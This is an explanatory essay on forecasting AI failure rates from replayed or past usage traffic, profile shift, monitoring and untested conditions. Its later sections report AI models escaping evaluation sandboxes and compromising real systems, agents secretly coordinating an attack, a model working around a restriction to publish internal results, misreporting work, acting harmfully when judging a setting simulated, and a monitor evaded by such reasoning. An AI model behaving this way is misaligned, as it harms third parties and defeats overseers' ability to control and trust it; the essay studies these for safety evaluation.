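An outside auditor can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic but can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations gathered in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three models answer 100,000 WildChat prefixes and compared the resulting rates with real ChatGPT rates. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

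*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to certify that a model meets a target. Replaying WildChat prompts revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although people wrote the prompts years before that model existed.

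The method did much worse on six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and misreporting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average multiplicative error of 3.6 that they give for all eight misalignment categories, since such an error cannot be below 1. A few extreme cases probably dominate the larger figure. The method's weakness in these categories is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

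Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader that sees only the confident answer can hardly tell that the reasoning contained doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appear in both rankings, theirs ordered 53 of 55 pairs the same way as one based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented conversations. This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious reading, that common failures such as made-up facts drive both rankings. They used an OpenAI model as the judge and acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second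 OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking, but it could have the same bias.

### One reply at a time

Replay regenerates a single reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose every conversation has five replies, and in 1% of conversations the new model misunderstands the first message and repeats the mistake in all five. In real use, 1% of its replies would be wrong. In a replay, the mistake can appear only when the sampled prefix is the first message, because later prefixes contain the old model's correct answers. The forecast is therefore 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate.

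In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This suggests that errors only a multi-turn simulation would catch are uncommon in ordinary chat. In long tasks, however, an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. In a later account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI says that an evaluation should reflect the length of tasks in real deployment.

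### Graders and a developer that checks itself

The same graders label the replayed and the real conversations. If they miss half of all failures in both, the forecast can match the measured failure rate even though both are half the true rate. Agreement therefore shows only that replay predicts the graders' labels. People need to check those labels to find out whether they are correct.

The difficulty grows if a new model's reasoning is harder to read. Suppose that graders catch 80% of one model's lies and 40% of its successor's. The measured rate of lying will halve even if the models lie equally often, and the check after release will seem to confirm the improvement. This concern applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags in the Codex simulation might mean better behaviour, poorer detection or both.

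The published tests of the method all appear to come from OpenAI, which chose the categories, wrote the graders and holds the data. To its credit, OpenAI registered its forecasts, reported that the main hypothesis failed and published its worst error. Other developers could repeat the study on their own traffic, and Williams and colleagues encourage them to test how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour.

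OpenAI has not completed the fifth step for every release. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but the OpenAI system card for GPT-5.6 says that the pipeline had since changed too much for a fair comparison with the real rates. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old graders and running them again after the release, even if it has better ones by then.

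## How fast usage shifts

A developer that replays traffic uses past prompts, and people may be asking for different things by the time a new model is in use. *Profile shift* is a change over time in the shares of the usage classes, or in what the classes contain. It can make a measured failure rate out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

### Shares, contents and new classes

The simplest shift is a change in the share of use that goes to different tasks. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 reports that educational tasks grew from 9.3% to 12.4% of Claude use.

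The mix of tasks within a class can also change while the class's share of use stays about the same. Coding made up 36% of use in that edition, close to the 37.2% that Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports for the first one. Within coding, however, creating new programs had gained 4.5 percentage points and debugging had lost 2.9. A developer that tracks only the share of coding would miss this shift, even though writing a new program and debugging an old one may go wrong in different ways.

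A new class appears when people start to do something they did not do before, but sorting usage into a fixed list of tasks can hide it. In February 2026, Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in its Claude.ai sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample. Anthropic sorts conversations into a fixed list of work tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations. With such a list, a five-hour session in which an agent repairs a program can get the same label as a single question about an error message.

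### How much a shift can change the failure rate

Let $p_i$ and $f_i$ be the old share and failure rate of class $i$, and $p'_i$ and $f'_i$ the new ones. The overall failure rate then changes by

$$\sum_i p'_i f'_i - \sum_i p_i f_i = \sum_i (p'_i - p_i)\,f_i + \sum_i p'_i\,(f'_i - f_i)$$

The first sum on the right is the effect of changed shares, and the second is the effect of changed contents. If every class keeps its failure rate, the second sum is zero and the equation reduces to the formula for errors in an estimated profile.

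A new class has an old share of zero, and nobody has measured its failure rate. If it makes up 0.1% of use, it could add up to 100 failures per 100,000 demands.

The *total variation distance* between two profiles is the share of use that has to move from one class to another to turn the first profile into the second:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p'_i - p_i|$$

If the class failure rates are fixed, the bound on errors in an estimated profile applies here too. The worst case is that all of this use moves from the class with the lowest failure rate to the class with the highest:

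$$\Big|\sum_i (p'_i - p_i)\,f_i\Big| \le D\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min})$$

Suppose that a model fails on 1% of the demands in one class and on one in 100,000 of all others. The risky class grows from 0.1% to 1% of use:

| | Risky class | All other use | Failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.999 × 0.00001 | 2.0 |
| After | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.00001 | 11.0 |

The failure rate is now five and a half times as high, although only 0.9% of use has moved. The bound is 0.009 × 0.00999, or about 9 per 100,000. It equals the increase exactly because there are only two classes.

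The distance also depends on how finely the developer divides usage into classes. Merging classes cannot increase $D$, because gains and losses within the merged class cancel. A distance calculated from a few broad categories is therefore a lower bound on the distance that subdividing them would give.

### Measured changes in ChatGPT and Claude use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest comparison. Its sample had about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard. Work accounted for about 47% of use in June 2024 and 27% a year later, Gizmodo reports. Its share fell because other messages grew faster, not because work messages declined. Most of the change came from existing users doing different things with ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not have predicted it just by tracking who signed up.

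The Decoder gives a complete three-way split of Claude.ai usage. Between November 2025 and February 2026, work fell from 46% to 45%, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The total variation distance is about 7.5 percentage points in twelve weeks. The table adds some longer series from Anthropic. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth.

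| Share of use | Period | Change | Percentage points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, ChatGPT | June 2024 to June 2025 | 47% to 27% | −1.7 |
| Personal, Claude.ai | November 2025 to February 2026 | 35% to 42% | +2.5 |
| Coursework, Claude.ai | November 2025 to February 2026 | 19% to 12% | −2.5 |
| Coding and related tasks, Claude.ai | March to November 2025 | 40% to 34% | −0.8 |
| Education, Claude.ai | January to November 2025 | 9% to 15% | +0.6 |
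| Directive, Claude.ai | January to August 2025 | 27% to 39% | +1.7 |
| Directive, Claude.ai | August to November 2025 | 39% to 32% | −2.3 |

The last two rows show that extending a trend can mislead. A straight line through the January and August 2025 figures would have given 44% for November. The actual figure was 32%, so assuming no change since August would have been closer.

Small classes can grow much faster in relative terms. Anthropic names two kinds of API use whose shares at least doubled in three months: automated sales outreach, such as drafting cold emails, and automated trading and market monitoring. At that pace, a class would grow tenfold in about ten months, as in the example above. But few classes will keep growing that fast, and Anthropic presumably chose these two because they had grown so much.

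Some changes happen within days and then reverse. The weekend rise in personal use of Claude is about twice the shift between November and February. Anthropic reports that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. A developer that samples two weeks in March would miss this peak, and one that samples only the week of the deadline would greatly overestimate how often people ask about tax.

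### Changes in products and counting

Some of these shifts can be explained at least partly by seasonal use or new users, rather than by a lasting change in what people want. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays, so that part should reverse when term starts. It also reports that sign-ups increased from around February, bringing in more casual users, who may well stay.

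Product changes can move usage between platforms. Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. This is a real shift in Claude.ai usage, but in Claude usage overall, some of it is the same work now done through the API. Anthropic also suggests that new features, including file creation and persistent memory, may have contributed to the fall in directive conversations in late 2025.

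The unit of counting can change too. Claude Code splits a job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. Suppose 100 customers each have one job and make one call for it, and then ten of them switch to an agent that makes 20 calls per job. Those ten still account for 10% of the jobs, but their share of calls rises from 10% to 69% (200 of 290), even though nobody has asked for anything new.

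Even the figures for a past period can change. Axios reported at the time that the first edition of the index classified 57% of use as augmentation, in which people work with the model, and 43% as automation. The January 2026 edition gives 56% and 41% for January 2025. A difference of one or two percentage points between editions may therefore come from the method alone.

The June 2026 edition is harder still to compare with earlier ones, because Anthropic changed the sampling and combined chat with Cowork. If traffic were equal every day, the weekday and weekend figures would give an average personal share of about 39%. The drop from 42% in February may not be a real fall, because the two figures cover different sets of products.

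The move to agents is probably the most important recent shift, but nobody has published a consistent series that tracks it. Anthropic says that most Claude use was still conversation a year before the June edition, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long-running tasks. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents alone were working six hours for every hour the company's employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. These figures show how far the shift can go, but Anthropic is hardly a typical company, so they don't measure how far usage has shifted elsewhere.

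When usage moves from chat to agents, the mix of models can change along with the operational profile. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models at the time of the June study, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. A user who takes the same request from chat to Claude Code may therefore get a different model as well as different tools. If failures then become more common, the developer can't attribute the increase to changed use without comparing the same model in both places.

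### Weekly failure rates within one deployment

Shares of use show that the profile is changing, but not whether the changes matter for safety. Williams and colleagues examined this more directly by calculating weekly misbehaviour rates for OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with less than half the median number of conversations. Across the categories of misbehaviour, the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median variation between one model and the next. Above the 75th percentile, variation between models was larger, so the largest changes came with new models.

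Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during each deployment. These changes to the system would affect the failure rate even if users kept sending the same messages, so we can't safely conclude that changes in users' prompts typically matter more than a new model does.

Chance may also explain some of the variation in rare categories. If the weekly rates come from the samples of about 200,000 conversations per model, an average week of the GPT-5 deployment had around 14,600 sampled conversations. A misbehaviour that occurs five times per 100,000 replies would then appear less than once a week on average. Its measured rate would jump between zero, 7 and 14 per 100,000 even if the true rate stayed the same. Fabricated facts are common enough to avoid this problem. At GPT-5.2's rate, an average week would have about 70 of them, with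 a standard error of around 12%.

OpenAI could separate the causes by having one model with a fixed system prompt answer prefixes from each week. Any differences larger than chance would then come from the prefixes. It could also run successive system prompts on the same prefixes.

Williams and colleagues chose long sampling periods because these cover more situations and are less sensitive to the season. They now think recent traffic may have been the better choice. In the GPT-5.4 forecast, the prompts were about 6 to 15 weeks older than the traffic they represented, and the sampling period included the Christmas holidays.

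A sample can be both recent and large. ChatGPT has enough traffic to supply 200,000 conversations from a single week, so the main limit on sample size is the cost of grading. OpenAI could take most of its sample from the last full week or two and add a smaller set from the same season a year earlier, to cover seasonal events such as tax deadlines.

A small company has to compromise between recent data and a large sample. Suppose it has 2,000 independent conversations a week, about 1% of them fail, and the failure rate is rising by 0.02 percentage points a week. An estimate from one week of conversations is recent, but its standard error is 0.22 percentage points. Using twelve weeks reduces the standard error to 0.06 points, but the estimate is then about 0.12 points below the current rate. Combining both errors gives a typical error of 0.22 points for one week, 0.12 for four weeks and 0.14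 for twelve weeks, so four weeks is the best of the three.

### Recalculating reliability without new tests

Telephone companies faced the same problem when they added services or marketed existing ones. Testing the whole system again for every possible change in use would have cost too much. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, proposed in 1995 that engineers recalculate the reliability from records of the original tests. The procedure has six steps:

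1. The engineers take the required mean time between failures from the specification.
2. Before testing, they estimate the number of faults in each part of the system. One way is capture-recapture, which infers how many faults everybody missed from the overlap between the faults that different inspectors found.
3. During testing, they record where they find faults, which tells them roughly how many remain in each part.
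4. They record how long each service takes to run.
5. They estimate the probability that each remaining fault causes a failure when its service runs.
6. They simulate the new pattern of use with random numbers and add up the running time until a remaining fault causes a failure.

In Wohlin's example, a system has four services and an estimated 15 faults. Testing under the old profile finds seven, and the system meets its requirement of 50 time units between failures. Wohlin then simulates use under a new profile with the eight remaining faults. The first six intervals between failures are 10.25, 1, 6.5, 20, 30 and 27 time units, all below 50. The engineers therefore need to test more before usage changes.

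The example relies on one random run, which engineers could now repeat thousands of times in seconds. The lack of data about rarely used parts of the system is a more serious weakness. One of Wohlin's remaining faults causes a failure every time its service runs, so it could have remained only if the original tests never ran that service. But then the engineers could not have learned from those tests how often the fault causes failures.

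The procedure also assumes that only the probabilities in the usage model change. It therefore can't handle an entirely new service, even though Wohlin gives new services as one reason usage changes. He says only practical experience can show whether the results match the reliability users see.

A language model has no countable set of remaining faults, but its developer can record a failure rate for each class of request and reweight the rates when the classes' shares of use change. This works only if the developer has measured the rare classes well. In the example of the growing class, a random sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 200 from that class, with two failures, giving a 95% interval of 0.12% to 3.6% for the class's failure rate. If the class then grew to 1% of use, the developer could only predict an overall failure rate between 2 and 37 per 100,000 replies. Grading 5,000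 replies from the class in advance would narrow this range to about 8 to 14. Even so, the prediction would be wrong if the requests within the class had changed.

### Monitoring and claims that expire

Monitoring each class's share of usage can give earlier warning than monitoring failures. If the risky class grows from 0.1% to 1% of usage, its count in 10,000 conversations rises from 10 to 100, which is easy to see. The expected number of failures rises only from 0.2 to 1.1, so the developer could easily see none.

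An imperfect classifier is often good enough for this purpose. One that catches 94% of the class and wrongly includes 0.5% of everything else would flag about 59 conversations before the change and 144 afterwards. Both figures are wrong, but the increase is still obvious, provided the classifier's error rates stay the same.

Zhao proposes a combination of light monitoring and occasional full assessments, instead of an equally expensive assessment for every release. Each reliability claim would state which versions of the service and the grader it covers and what kind of use it assumes. It would also have a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier reassessment. Zhao distinguishes changes in the service, the profile and the oracle because each can invalidate a different part of the evidence. A developer that has kept good records may therefore be able to repeat only part of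 the work:

| What has changed | What the developer may be able to keep | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model, system prompt or filters | The recorded prompts and their shares | The replies and their grades |
| Shares of the classes | The failure rate of each class | The shares and the weighted total |
| Requests within a class | The failure rates of the other classes | The sample from that class |
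| Grader or its instructions | The recorded replies | The grades |

The trigger for a reassessment should be a measured number, such as "requests to move money exceed 0.3% of tasks in any week." A company that would rather not stop can argue about whether a "material change in use" has occurred, but a numerical limit is much harder to dismiss.

### How often to estimate again

The three-way split on Claude.ai shifted by about 0.6 percentage points a week, and the split between work and other use on ChatGPT shifted by about 0.4. Suppose a developer will tolerate a change of five failures per 100,000. The table uses the bound to estimate roughly how long it would take to reach that change if use kept shifting at the same speed in the worst possible direction.

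| Gap between the highest and lowest class failure rates | Shift that the developer can tolerate | Time at Claude.ai's speed | Time at ChatGPT's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per 100,000 | 10 percentage points | 16 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 1,000 per 100,000 | 0.5 percentage points | 6 days | 9 days |

Use rarely moves straight from the safest class to the most dangerous one, which biases these times downward. The measured speeds also miss all movement within the two or three very broad categories they come from, which biases the times upward.

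Tracking one risky class gives a more useful answer. Suppose the class in the earlier example starts at 0.1% of use and doubles every three months, like the fast-growing API workflows. The overall failure rate would rise from 2 per 100,000 to 3 after three months, 5 after six and 9 after nine. A claim that the rate is below 4 per 100,000 would stop being true late in the fifth month.

A reasonable start for a chatbot would therefore be to count each class's share of usage every week and remeasure the class failure rates every three months. A service with a few very risky classes needs to monitor those classes' shares daily, because a spike can be short. Tax questions, for example, became several times as common for only a couple of days.

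Outsiders can't keep to such a timetable with published data. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed its last update as 26 June, and the June edition used conversations from April and May. Anyone who weighted failure rates by the dashboard's usage shares was working with a profile about six months old.

A developer's model may change before its usage does. OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 after about three months and to GPT-5.2 about a month later. The developer has to measure failure rates again for each release, even if usage has not shifted.

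## Conditions that past traffic does not contain

A developer that measures its traffic every week still learns nothing about situations that have never occurred in it. Suppose an email assistant can read a user's inbox and draft replies, and its developer has a log of a million conversations. Resignation letters are rare in this log, but it contains no case of the assistant sending a message to the wrong person, because the assistant has never been able to send anything.

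### Rare conditions and absent ones

The developer can estimate how often the assistant fails on resignation letters by grading more of them and reweighting the result. This doesn't work for sent messages, because a weight of 1,000 on zero records still contributes nothing. Let $w$ be the share of future demands that arise under conditions absent from the log. The probability of failure on demand is then

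$$\text{PFD} = (1-w)\,f_{\text{old}} + w\,f_{\text{new}}$$

The log provides an estimate of $f_{\text{old}}$, the failure rate under the recorded conditions, but $f_{\text{new}}$, the rate under new conditions, could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose $f_{\text{old}}$ is 10 per 100,000 and the developer lets the assistant start sending emails, which it does in 5% of tasks. The overall rate could be anywhere from 9.5 to about 5,010 per 100,000. Another million records of drafting would hardly change this range.

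The reason a condition is missing also matters. If users could have asked for something and nobody did in a million independent conversations, its share of use under that profile is probably below three in a million. But if the system made the event impossible, the count would have been zero whatever its future share, so a zero count puts no upper limit on that share.

Williams and colleagues accept this limit on deployment simulation. They describe their forecasts as estimates for the sampled traffic and don't claim that the method would still work after a step change in model capabilities. They add that even stratified sampling would miss new risks that old prompts don't bring out.

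The developer could replay the old messages with sending switched on. This would reveal some failures, such as the assistant sending a draft that the user wanted to check first. But the people who wrote those messages knew the assistant could only draft. Once it can send, they will start to write things like "tell everyone the meeting has moved".

### Attackers

Ordinary users who get a bad answer rephrase the question or give up, but attackers look for failures and repeat whatever produces them. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 wordings of a forbidden request, each with an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the model's safeguards. The chance that at least one works is 63%. The attacker can then publish that wording and reuse it, perhaps succeeding nearly every time. If 10 of every 100,000 messages soon use it, the failure rate rises by up to 10 per 100,000, although the model has not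 changed.

An estimate from past traffic assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a stable profile. But attackers choose their next input based on which earlier ones didn't work, and they use an input more often once it makes the system fail. Last month's attacks are also a poor guide to next month's, since the developer has probably blocked many of them.

For security, it is more useful to know how long a capable team with a given budget needs to find a working attack than how often an average message causes a failure. Zhao likewise separates security from reliability and says that a security argument requires its own threat analysis.

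Testing a defence on fixed recordings can also make it look too strong. Anthropic ran its cyber classifiers, which block actions that could help an attack, on recordings of three incidents in which its own models broke into real systems. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each recording, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But an attacker would try to get past the classifiers, which the models in these recordings were not doing.

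### New tools and permissions

If the company in Zhao's example lets its billing assistant issue refunds, a misread policy can lead to a wrong payment instead of wrong advice. The company can learn from its log how often the assistant misreads policies, but not how often an employee would have caught the mistake before a payment went out, or what customers will ask for once they know the assistant can pay them.

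Greater persistence, like a new tool, can lead a model into conditions that past traffic does not contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. When earlier models met a restriction in their *sandbox*, the isolated environment where they run code, they stopped and reported back to the user. The new model often kept trying. In one evaluation, it spent an hour finding a way around a restriction and then published results that OpenAI had told it to share only inside the company. A log of the earlier models' work would end at the restriction, so it would contain no prefixes from the hour the new model spent looking for a way around it.

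### Internal use, training runs and evaluations

Developers run models for months before release, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

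METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents told each other what worked, so their failures were not independent.

Anthropic then searched its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Few consumer chats combine an instruction to attack something, a false description of the environment and the absence of the usual safeguards. OpenAI's evaluation also included tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI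 found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident.

Unlike the email assistant's developer, OpenAI and Anthropic already had records of the missing conditions and could have sampled them. OpenAI's review found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during an earlier training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

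Even with these records, a pooled failure rate would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six affected runs among 141,006, or about four per 100,000. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and the total of seven affected runs is about 1.5 per 100 million. Neither rate is the chance that a model attacks a real system when its task has no permitted solution and the internet is open, because neither 141,006 nor 481 million is the number of runs in that situation.

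### A condition that has not yet arisen

Suppose that two models have behaved identically in every conversation so far. One would continue to behave well if it could switch off its own monitoring, and the other would not, but neither has had the chance. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a model is of the safe kind, $H$ the hypothesis that it is of the harmful kind, and $D$ the record of its behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

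$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid S)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(S)}$$

Both hypotheses predict the record equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1. After a million good conversations, the odds that the model is harmful are the same as before.

A model's behaviour can change under conditions much less dramatic than control of its monitoring. Anthropic built simulated versions of its incidents to test later models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they said they believed the environment was a simulation. In two of the original incidents, models had written that they believed the real internet was a simulation.

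### From a low failure rate to a safe disposition

A model's *disposition* is how it tends to behave across conditions, including conditions it has not yet met. The argument from a low failure rate to a safe disposition needs several premises:

1. Graders found few failures in a random sample of recorded use.
2. The sample follows the operational profile and the graders are accurate, so the model rarely fails in ordinary use.
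3. Ordinary use gives the model enough opportunities to fail in the ways that matter.
4. The model behaves in new conditions as it does in familiar ones.
5. Therefore, the model has a safe disposition.

A developer can support the first two premises by sampling carefully and checking the labels, but the third is often false. Suppose an agent had the opportunity to delete another team's files in only 20 of a million recorded tasks, and never did. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such deletions is three per million tasks, but 14% of the tasks that offer the opportunity. The limit per task is low mostly because the agent seldom had the opportunity.

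Anthropic's simulated scenarios are evidence against the fourth premise. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a fictional system and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic designed the exercise so that the only solution was outside the permitted scope. In other scenarios, the model could not complete a software task without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture-the-flag | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, software tasks |
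|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anyone who had seen only the software tasks would have concluded that Mythos 5.1 respects boundaries. Sonnet 4.6 did better than Mythos 5 in one setting and worse in the other. (Anthropic says that Mythos 5 did worst across all the replications, which doesn't fit its own figures for the sandbox.)

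Inferring a disposition from a single good outcome is also risky. In its July report, Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped an attack when it realised that the target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. Anthropic later reran the model from the same point many times, and the model stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts.

Frequent lying in ordinary chats is still good evidence that a model does not have a safe disposition. A low rate of lying makes it unlikely that the model has a strong tendency to misbehave in ways that ordinary use would bring out.

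### Whether most harm comes from ordinary use

One argument for using failure rates is that most of the harm so far has probably come from ordinary use, because there is so much of it. At GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts, a service that gives ten million replies a day would give about 32,000 that contain invented facts. For harms of this kind, the failure rate and the severity of each failure are the right things to measure.

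Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic considers the behaviours in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says release safeguards would provide further protection. But this is the company's own judgement, and the sandbox scenarios weaken it somewhat because they involved software and data work rather than hacking. Those scenarios were also deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

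The incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR do not count harms by source, so they can't settle the question. Any such count would also miss many harms. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August. Harm from ordinary use also goes unrecorded, for instance when someone follows bad advice and never learns that it was bad.

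Even if ordinary use has caused most of the harm so far, it may not account for most of the expected harm. Suppose ordinary use produces 10,000 failures a year that cost $10 each, or $100,000 in total. Suppose also that a condition absent from the records has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. There is about a 90% chance that this loss will not occur in ten years. All the recorded harm would then come from ordinary use, even though the expected loss from the unrecorded condition was ten times as large.

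### Substitutes for the missing traffic

*Hazard analysis* starts with an accident and works backwards to the conditions that would allow it. For the billing assistant to issue a large wrong refund, it has to misread a policy, have permission to pay and face no check on the amount. The company can then see that a spending limit would help, even without knowing how often any of these conditions occurs. Zhao treats hazard analysis as a necessary addition to reliability evidence in any argument about safety. However, hazard analysis gives no probabilities, and people leave out conditions that they haven't thought of. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that both lacked a solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

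Constructed scenarios can measure the failure rate under a condition that somebody has thought of. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of 150 capture-the-flag runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 39%. How much this adds to the overall failure rate depends on how often the condition occurs in use. If it occurs once in a million tasks, it adds 0.03 failures per 100,000 tasks, and if it occurs once in 1,000, it adds 31. This thousandfold difference is far larger than the sampling error. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise, and that the true rate is probably lower because its automated auditor actively tries to provoke misbehaviour. The models also correctly took their surroundings to be simulated, so they might have acted differently in real ones.

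When a model behaves well in a scenario, the result is more informative if another model fails the same scenario. None of Anthropic's production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore elicit such attacks, at least from a model inclined to make them.

Staged release can reveal conditions that nobody thought of. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access to its long-running model, saw failures that its earlier evaluations had missed, and paused access. It restored limited access after building new evaluations and a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. When OpenAI replayed tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Since OpenAI designed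 the safeguards in response to failures like these, the test is better evidence that they catch similar failures than that they catch new kinds.

The number of tasks in each stage of a rollout limits how low a failure rate it can establish. If 3,000 independent tasks produce no serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, expanding straight to three million tasks could cause 3,000 failures, while expanding to 30,000 would cause about 30. If none occurred in those 30,000, the limit would fall to about 0.01%. This calculation assumes that the model stays the same and that early users resemble later ones, which may not be true if the early users are employees.

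It also requires monitors that detect failures. One of Anthropic's monitors, when run on the Mythos 5 incident, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Even a good monitor can detect a failure too late if it reviews only finished work.

The most direct remedy is to limit use to conditions the developer has tested. Zhao's billing assistant can't issue a wrong refund as long as it has no permission to pay. OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving GPT-6 Astra, and kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until they met that standard. Such limits keep $w$ in the formula small. If the limits fail in one task in 10,000, the untested conditions can add at most 10 failures per 100,000 tasks.

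The developer has to make sure the limits work, since Anthropic's incidents began with a restriction that existed only in the prompt. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to check the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false.

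Strict limits also make a product less useful, so companies will face pressure to relax them. Each time a company grants a new permission, $w$ rises again, and the company's old log has no records of the newly allowed use.
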